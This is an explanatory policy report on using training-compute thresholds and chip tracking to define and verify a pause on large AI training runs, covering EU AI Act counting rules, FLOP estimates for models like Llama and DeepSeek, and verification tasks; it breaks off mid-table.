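# Compute thresholds and chip verification as a way to decide which AI training runs a pause would cover

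## What a pause on large training runs has to define and check

A pause on AI development is a binding halt to a defined class of AI training, either for a set time or until some condition is met. The authority imposing it would have to specify which training runs must stop, and someone outside the companies would need a way to check whether they had stopped. Most proposals use computing power, or "compute", for both purposes. They would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train any one model and enforce the limit by tracking the specialised chips that large runs need.

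These questions became pressing in 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities must advance more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He ranked the agreements that governments might reach from easiest to hardest and put a full pacing or "pause" last, after bans on narrow uses such as making biological weapons, joint testing of models, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown, though Altman added that pacing does not mean stopping (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement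 on safety*, Associated Press, 2026). Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that the necessary coordination between countries was currently "highly unrealistic". Part of that difficulty is political, and a chip registry will not remove it. But a government that cannot check on its rivals has another reason to refuse a pause, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board argued in *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) that trusted ways to verify claims about advanced AI could ease an arms race between states.

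### Training runs, chips and clusters

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. A training run computes those numbers from data. The computer passes some data through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. The first stage, pre-training, uses general data and has traditionally taken most of the computation. In post-training, developers adapt the pre-trained model, for example by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Inference is running the finished model to answer users.

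A rule on training runs therefore has to specify which stages it covers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended counting only pre-training. Fine-tuning at that time usually took about 1% as much compute, and developers repeat it many times on the same model, so counting it would add work for little gain in accuracy. They also cited estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would. Leaving out these later stages may be tolerable in a rule that only requires companies to report, but a pause that left them out would let developers keep improving every model they already had.

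The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measure the total work in a run, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measure the speed of the hardware. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, a single A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week and would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25, the figure at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties.

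Developers carry out training runs this large by using thousands of AI accelerators at once. These chips are built for matrix arithmetic, which makes up nearly all of the work. Nvidia's H100, a common reference point, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At peak speed, ten thousand H100s could perform 10^25 operations in twelve days. Real runs lose time while chips wait for data or for each other, and at 40% of peak speed the same job would take 29 days.

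Chips that work together on one job form a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses the word for any compute that operates as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. The chips are usually in one data centre, because they exchange results constantly and distance makes this less efficient. The same chips can also do inference, which already took up the majority of AI compute in 2024, so an inspector who finds a large cluster running at full power learns very little about whether anyone is training a model on it.

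### Why proposals count compute

People fear AI for its capabilities, and Lifland and colleagues define pacing as moderating when systems above a specified capability level appear. But capability is a poor trigger for a pause because nobody can test a model before it exists. Testing it afterwards is also unreliable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns for a halt, writes in its *Summary* (2026) of verification methods that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Testing after training may also come too late. Sastry and colleagues point out that running a single copy of a finished model takes little compute, and that thieves or the developer itself can spread copies widely.

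A developer can estimate a run's compute before training starts, from the architecture and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway because a leading run ties up tens of thousands of chips. Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to manipulate to get under a limit. A company could tune a model to score below a limit on a particular test without making it much less useful, but using less compute with the same algorithm generally produces a weaker model. An outside party such as a cloud provider can also measure a customer's compute use without seeing the customer's code or data.

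All of this depends on the link between compute and danger, which is loose. Researchers have found scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows. Lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. These correlations have exceptions, so Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They were partly answering Hooker, who in 2024 questioned whether compute tracks risk at all and warned that thresholds might soon be obsolete. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations each year, which Heim and Koessler expected to weaken the proxy gradually.

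The argument that compute is the input to regulate took its standard form in Sastry and colleagues, a paper by nineteen authors from OpenAI, research institutes and universities. It rests on four properties:

- Compute is detectable. A leading cluster holds tens of thousands of chips, fills a building the size of several football fields and draws tens of megawatts.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, while anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.
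- It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and each model of chip has a known speed.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four properties, and rated data, algorithms and skilled people high on none. These ratings are judgements, and they come with caveats. Compute would be harder to detect if an operator put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, or spread training over many sites. Sastry and colleagues also warn that compute rules could expose private or commercial information and concentrate power, and they disagree among themselves about which rules would be desirable. The supply chain has changed somewhat since. *An International Agreement to Prevent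 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, notes that China has an emerging chip industry, but still describes monitoring production as quite feasible.

### Duties, prohibitions and two kinds of threshold

A pause would forbid training runs above a compute threshold, whereas the EU's AI Act allows them but places extra duties on the developer. Above 10^25 operations, the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

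A reporting threshold set too low makes some harmless projects file paperwork, whereas a prohibition set too low stops them. If the prohibition is set too high, a dangerous run can lawfully go ahead. Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as an initial filter that picks out models for closer study, and that the final requirements should depend on the findings. They compare it to American environmental practice, in which a certain concentration of a contaminant triggers a full risk assessment. They argue that cruder measures should be paired with less burdensome and less definitive requirements. A flat ban above a number of operations is about as burdensome and definitive as a requirement can be, so their defence of thresholds does not by itself justify using one to define a pause. They accept precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided that regulators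 can lift them if they prove unnecessary. A temporary pause with a way to apply for exemptions would fit this condition better than a permanent ban.

Advocates of a halt can reply that a filter helps only if someone can examine the model in time and trust the result, which MIRI doubts. Some of their proposals combine the two kinds of threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals for international agreements. It calls a threshold "strict" if activity above it is forbidden and "regulated" if activity above it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the eight proposals give figures, with strict limits on a training run ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of those four add a regulated band that starts at a hundredth of the strict limit, which would let inspectors see runs well before they reach the forbidden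 size.

Thresholds also differ in what they measure. Some count the total FLOP in a training run, while others measure a cluster's speed in FLOP/s, regardless of how it is used. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had both. Developers had to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and owners had to report any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second. At peak speed, a cluster with exactly that capacity would complete a 10^26 run in about twelve days.

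A cluster threshold is easier to check, because an inspector can count hardware without knowing what it computes. It is also less precise, since it applies equally to a company that only serves models to customers. It limits the size of a run only if the rule also limits time, because a cluster a hundred times slower would finish the same run in a little over three years. MIRI also warns that close monitoring of large data centres gives a cheater a reason to split a run among small ones.

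Some recent proposals do not limit individual training runs. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research and move the rest to serving customers and to safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, by one year, and they think that is most likely not enough. The size of any one run matters less under such a cap, but auditors would still need to know what each company's chips were doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors would need this information even for rules that don't mention compute, such as a delay before a company may use a new model internally. Someone with unmonitored chips could use them to break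 the rule.

### Three tasks of enforcement

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control, which is close to Lifland's point. They derive three tasks from this principle.

The authorities must keep new chips inside the monitored system, following each one from the factory through packaging and testing to a declared data centre. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists factory-stage measures, including inspections of chip plants, controls on their equipment and surveillance to detect new plants. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres train no AI and the chip supply chain has few entry points. If nobody can monitor production or prevent smuggling, the draft treaty's fallback is to ban new AI chips altogether, which would also prevent their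 beneficial uses.

Those verifying a pause must also find the chips that already exist outside the system. Countries would declare most of these when they join the agreement. To find the rest, which someone has failed to declare or has hidden, verifiers rely on satellite images, electricity records, sales documents, informants and intelligence.

Finally, they must stop monitored chips from carrying out banned runs. Most chips that serve users can also train models, so inspectors need to check an owner's claim that a cluster runs only inference. MIRI's list of methods includes activity logs, repeating a sample of the declared work on trusted hardware, and classifying workloads by their power draw and network traffic. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a workable regime would probably allow small or narrow training runs, so inspectors would have to tell forbidden training from permitted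 training as well as from inference. If they cannot, states might have to power down the chips and let rivals confirm it. That would work, but it would end the income from inference and make restraint far more expensive.

A failure in one task undermines the others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) observes that checks on monitored chips cannot reach a secret data centre, though they can still stop its discoveries from being used in the largest clusters, which would be monitored under most plausible regimes. Wasil, Reed and colleagues had already looked for ways to detect both unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Progress on one task can also make another easier. For example, if no new chips can leave the system, the search for hidden chips covers only a fixed, ageing stock.

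Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals pay most attention to monitored chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as algorithms improve and the forbidden quantity of compute fits into smaller buildings. They consider the other two tasks more robust, because the supply chain remains concentrated and inspectors can always cut the power to a facility they control. They assess only technical feasibility, leaving out law, commerce and sovereignty. They also don't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors.

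Nine cases test these ideas. The EU's AI Act, the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, American legislation and MIRI's draft treaty help show where a threshold can be set and what it would cover. US export controls show how well a government can track new chips. Proof-of-training schemes are meant to check what declared chips compute, and satellite and power surveys are meant to find undeclared chips. The last two cases, a model trained across the internet and training on consumer or Chinese hardware, involve runs that might avoid the monitored system entirely.

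## The EU AI Act: how the operations in a training run are counted

The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold, and the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, has published detailed rules on how to count compute towards it. The Act does not pause any training runs, but a pause based on a compute threshold would require the same calculation.

### What the threshold triggers

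The Act singles out general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Article 51 presumes such capabilities in any general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train. The Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the category after assessing it. The EU amended the Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), but the threshold is still 10^25 in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026.

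A company whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. It must also meet the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower figure to identify general-purpose models. A model probably counts as one if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

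The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect a year later. The Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The guidelines also list a power to have a model recalled from the market, but no power to forbid a training run.

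The duties also depend on the model reaching the EU market, wherever its developer is based. The Act's definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. But the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in-house for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) therefore warns companies against assuming that an unreleased model is out of scope. A pause could not keep the research exemption, because powerful models that never leave the laboratory are among the things a pause would be meant to prevent.

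### Counting from the chips

The Commission accepts two ways of estimating a run's compute. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilisation

The number of chips times their peak speed is the most operations the cluster could perform per second. Multiplying this by the length of the run in seconds gives the most it could have performed during the run, and multiplying again by utilisation gives the number it actually performed. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

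One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed image model whose developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%, which gives about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, just over the threshold for a general-purpose model. At a utilisation of 30%, the same chip-hours would give 6.5 × 10^22 operations, which is below the threshold.

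Utilisation is therefore the weak term in the formula. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), put it at 20% to 60% for language models. (Heim, who wrote the earlier paper on thresholds with Koessler, is one of the four authors.)

### Counting from the model

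The other method needs no information about chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Before training, developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum. This forward pass takes about two operations per parameter. A backward pass then works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. It involves two calculations, each about the same size as the forward pass. One traces the error back through the model's layers, and the other finds how much each parameter contributed to it. The backward pass therefore adds about four operations, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

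Developers sometimes freeze part of a model and train only the rest. Each frozen parameter requires four operations per token, because the developer can skip calculating how to change it.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU threshold.

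The formula leaves out some of the work of attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. Most of Llama's training used passages of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5% used passages of 131,000. A detailed count that includes these effects comes to 4.06 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues consider the gap of about 6% small enough to recommend the simple formula in most cases, but they would want the detailed count if developers began to train mainly on very long texts.

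### How well the two counts agree

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, which together peak at about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Performing 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take them 67 days at 40% utilisation, 134 days at 20%, or 45 days at 60%. Large runs usually last two to four months, so the hardware is consistent with the count from parameters. But it would also be consistent with a count half or twice as large. An inspector would need the logged running time and utilisation to check the count more precisely.

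For 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier work in which the methods stayed within a factor of two of each other even when the researchers had to guess some inputs. They propose that companies report both figures and that the regulator use the geometric mean, which for a typical pair would lie within about 18% of either one. (The study's annex says harmonic mean instead, which for a typical pair makes almost no difference.)

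The Commission did not adopt this and instead lets companies choose a method, provided that the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. This margin is smaller than the average gap between the two methods, though a developer with complete records should make more accurate estimates than outsiders working from published details. With a 30% margin, a company that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used slightly more than 10^25. The rules for a pause would therefore have to specify whether the threshold applies to a developer's best estimate or to the top of its margin of error.

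The methods can also agree without confirming that the count is right. The utilisation figure that Erben and colleagues describe compares the tokens a cluster processes per second with the most it could process, given the model's architecture. Calculating that maximum requires an estimate of operations per token, which the factor of 6 supplies. If a company puts this utilisation figure into the hardware formula, the chips and the running time cancel out and the formula returns 6 × parameters × tokens. An independent check needs a measure of how busy the chips were that is not derived from the model's architecture.

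Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware count for regulation. It is simple, it works for any training technique, and cloud providers can confirm part of it without the company revealing its model's architecture or the size of its dataset. At very large scale, they would accept averages for the whole cluster, because one chip fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 and a regulator could do little with a separate log from each chip.

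The hardware count adds up everything the chips did. If a rule leaves out certain activities, the developer has to separate them, and only a count based on the model can assign operations to particular techniques. A hardware count also misses work on machines that the developer does not control, such as another company's model reached over the internet. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against a definition that excludes specific techniques, but the Commission's definition excludes several.

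### What belongs in the total

The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under Recital 111, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles, this covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The European Commission turned this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They may leave out evaluations and safety testing, failed experiments, and research that helps only through what staff learn from it.

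The Act's count is broader than the pre-training count that Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024. The choice between them hardly mattered for Llama 3.1 405B, since fine-tuning on example answers added only about 1% more compute, by Erben and colleagues' estimate. It matters more as developers move compute into later stages of training.

Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test that would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, or that produces training material which depends on the model's current state. They would also let a company skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked about one of them. The two sets of rules agree on many cases but produce very different totals in some.

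Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The formula includes only the parameters that each token passes through. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token therefore counts as a 50-billion-parameter model, and its developer could train it on twenty times as many tokens as a conventional trillion-parameter model before reaching the threshold.

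Chips work faster with less precise numbers, typically performing twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. The Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, so the same chips running for the same time can produce twice the total in 8-bit. An estimate from the hardware formula can therefore be wrong by a factor of two if it uses the wrong format. Erben and colleagues support equal counting because, at the same number of operations, higher precision makes a model only marginally better. They also point to experimental designs that replace most multiplications with simple additions, and suggest that for these the 6 in the formula based on model and data size might fall as low as 0.16. That figure is only a rough indication because they derived it from energy use rather than a count of operations. Still, such designs show that a threshold in floating-point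 operations relies on developers continuing to use floating-point arithmetic.

**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. The Commission counts the computation used to generate this data, including data the developer threw away, unless the data is publicly accessible. In its example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation used to generate all 100.

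The effect can be large. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. If the model generating the samples is the same size as the one being trained on them, and all the samples are the same length, generating 100 samples takes 200 units of computation and training on ten takes 60. The Commission's total is therefore 260.

Erben and colleagues would count only the 60 and leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. They argue that a synthetic dataset keeps its value after the run and can train other models, so making one is more like collecting human text than like training a model. They also doubt that an auditor could tell which text in a dataset came from a model, or which model wrote it. One public collection they mention drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. They acknowledge that their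 recommendation conflicts with recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the things to count.

The Commission's version follows the law more closely, but it depends on developers keeping honest records of data they discarded. It also exempts public data, so a company could lower its total by publishing its data, although competitors could then use it too.

**Learning from the model's own attempts.** The two approaches agree again when a model generates its own training material as it learns. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. They would count the search, because the positions it produced depended on the model's current state and would be much less useful for training a different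 model. The Commission's general rule leads to the same result. The formula based on parameters and tokens would miss nearly all of these operations unless the developer added the search separately, whereas the hardware count would include it automatically.

**Teacher models.** In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues would add the teacher's training to the student's total. Erben and colleagues would count the operations used to run the teacher during the student's training, which are usually far fewer. A company can therefore use 10^26 operations to train a teacher and declare a much lower figure for a student that has learned a good deal from it. The Act still applies to the teacher if the company puts it on the market. A pause would stop developers from training new teachers above the threshold,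 but they could still use any large model that existed before the pause to train students below the threshold.

**Merged models.** Developers can average the parameters of several models into one. The Commission adds up the compute that went into all of them. Erben and colleagues do much the same for ordinary merging, counting any shared starting point only once, though they note that merging adds less capability than the total suggests. When a developer uses finished models as the experts in a new mixture-of-experts model, they recommend counting only the largest model's compute. Ten models of 10^25 operations each would then count as 10^25, while the Commission's rule implies a total of 10^26. They concede that their method would let a developer hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, and say that regulators should reconsider if anyone starts doing this.

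The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model. Later training therefore adds to the total, and a model that started below 10^25 operations can cross the threshold after release.

A different company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. As an indicative test, the Commission counts a change as significant if it used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The Commission chose a relative test because the same change takes more compute on a larger model.

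A third of the operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B is nearly 1.3 × 10^25. Another company could therefore retrain the model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, more than the Act's own threshold, and stay below the test's limit. A pause that used this rule would allow retraining on a scale that it forbade for new models. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the test's limit in 2025 and says it may change its approach.

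### When a developer has to notify

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of when its model crosses the threshold, or when it "becomes known" that it will. Because developers plan their compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the company must keep tracking its actual and expected compute use for as long as it develops the model.

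In its notification, the company gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it arrived at that number. The estimate is still the company's own, and confirming it would require a way to check what the chips computed. If a company fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model and impose a fine.

Erben and colleagues looked at how early a company could know. The table below simplifies their timeline, which is based on limited public information and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

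| Stage | Usual timing | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | Available chips and a rough idea of the model |
| Designing the architecture | 1–3 months before | Approximate parameters and amount of data |
| Small trial runs | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and a better estimate |
| Committing the chips | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and a confident estimate |
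| End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | Actual total |

They recommend notification when the company commits the chips, because by then the estimate is reliable and the main expense has not yet begun. Elsewhere in the study, they put this first notice three to four weeks before training. A company that commits its chips only a few days before the start could begin training before notifying the Commission and still meet the Act's two-week limit. That does no harm if the company needs no permission to start. A pause would need earlier notice, when estimates are less reliable, and would have to forbid the company from starting until it had an answer.

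The timeline also depends on a run having a clear beginning. Erben and colleagues expect some developers to move towards updating models continuously, so that compute builds up without a single moment when the developer commits to a run. They suggest applying the duty when a developer decides to adopt a training plan that will cross the threshold within a set period.

When a company notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite its compute. It must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Promising safeguards is not enough, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. An exemption from a pause could work similarly, but a company seeking one before training could offer only forecasts.

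### How many models are above the line

The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that it believes took fewer but cannot rule out. This is the latest full count, but it stops in mid-2025, so the true number in late 2026 must be higher. Epoch counts different versions built on the same large model as one. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took the most operations of any model on the list, at about 4.6 × 10^26.

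Most of these figures are uncertain because developers no longer publish the inputs to either formula. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and calls ten speculative. Where it lacks details of a language model's training, it often estimates compute from test scores, using the relationship between compute and performance in models whose compute it knows. When Epoch tried this on models with known totals, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator might use test scores to decide which developers to question, but could not use them to establish whether a particular run had exceeded a limit.

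Forecasts suggest that the number of models above compute thresholds will grow rapidly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 models will have passed 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The first model in its data to pass 10^26 was Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI counted only notable, publicly announced models and grouped later versions with the model they came from, so a law that counted each version would cover more.

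Because of this growth, Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26. They think the Commission can properly examine only a limited number of models, and that the 10^25 threshold already covers older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would aim to cover the ten to twenty most advanced models and review the threshold twice a year. Article 51 allows the Commission to change the threshold as technology develops, but the July 2026 text keeps it at 10^25.

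Raising the threshold makes sense for a regulator that wants to study the newest models. A pause meant to hold capabilities at a fixed level would have to lower its threshold over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute.

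## DeepSeek's models: capability that a fixed threshold misses

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that anyone can download. It matched leading American models on many tests, yet DeepSeek trained it with about a third of the 10^25 operations that trigger the EU's extra duties. Other developers have since built strong models with similar amounts of compute. A pause with its threshold fixed at 10^25 operations would have allowed most of these runs.

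### The operations behind DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but each token passes through only 37 billion of them. DeepSeek-AI (2024), in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, put the training data at 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training took:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters, but they have to trust DeepSeek for the number of training tokens. The hardware figures offer a rough check. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, for a total of 2.664 million chip-hours. If the token count is right, each chip averaged 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 34% of its 16-bit peak, which is normal. But DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, where the peak is twice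 as high. At half of that peak, the same chips would have performed about 10^25 operations in the same time. The chip-hours are therefore consistent with DeepSeek's account, but they don't rule out a larger run.

Extending V3 to handle longer texts and post-training it added about 5% to the chip-hours used in pre-training. DeepSeek's total leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and may leave out the compute another DeepSeek model used to generate training examples for V3. The European Commission would count that compute, but the extra work would have to use twice as much compute as pre-training to take V3 past 10^25 operations.

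In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it scored lower on factual questions in English. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, reports that V3 also outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1. Earlier in 2024, Meta had used more than eleven times as many operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 as DeepSeek used to train V3.

### The models that followed

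DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has the same architecture as V3, and DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems step by step. *LLMs4All* rates its reasoning as equal to that of OpenAI's o1, at a much lower training cost. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts training compute at about 4 × 10^24 operations for R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open model that OpenAI released later in 2025. Both figures are well below the EU threshold.

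For some other models, the developers have published the parameter and token counts used in the formula. The table includes Kimi K2, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and two DeepSeek models. Their figures come from the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The table covers only pre-training.

| Model | Year | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
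| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

V4-Flash took fewer operations to train than V3, but DeepSeek reports that the pre-trained V4-Flash beats the pre-trained V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks. When V4-Flash reasons at length, it scores comparably to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tests, though it is weaker on factual knowledge and on the hardest multi-step tasks.

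V4-Pro's pre-training compute came within 3% of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields and distilled them into one. If that work took more than 3 × 10^23 operations and all of it counts toward the threshold, V4-Pro exceeds it. The 3% gap is far smaller than the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has probably crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters, so it would reach the threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens. That is slightly more than Kimi K2's total and half of what DeepSeek used for V4. On release, K3 ranked third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of overall performance, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI (Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter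 open-weight models*, 2026). Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls the largest open model in the world. Other developers have kept their models small. The largest model in the *K2-Horizon* (2026) family uses 23.6 billion parameters per token and would need about 71 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

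How close these models are to the frontier depends on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by an independent commentator, puts Kimi K3 about one and a half months behind the best American models on the Artificial Analysis index. On an Epoch AI index that gives more weight to difficult benchmarks, the lag is four to five months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that open models had trailed closed ones by four months since January. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind in reasoning. So developers with modest budgets have mostly reached capability levels that others had reached a few months earlier.

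### Better algorithms and data

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The term is slightly misleading because better training data also contributes to the fall.

The standard estimate dates from 2024, when Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a scaling law in which a model's prediction error depends on its number of parameters, N, and its amount of training data, D:

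error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and the other two terms shrink as N and D grow. The researchers then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year, so a newer model is treated as if it were larger and had more data. The growth rates that best fitted the models imply that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a total gain of 22,000-fold over the period, which averages closer to 2.5-fold a year.

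At a threefold yearly gain, a result that takes 10^25 operations today takes 3.3 × 10^24 next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after. It reaches 10^24 after 25 months. Newer estimates are mostly faster:

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Time from 10^25 to 10^24 |
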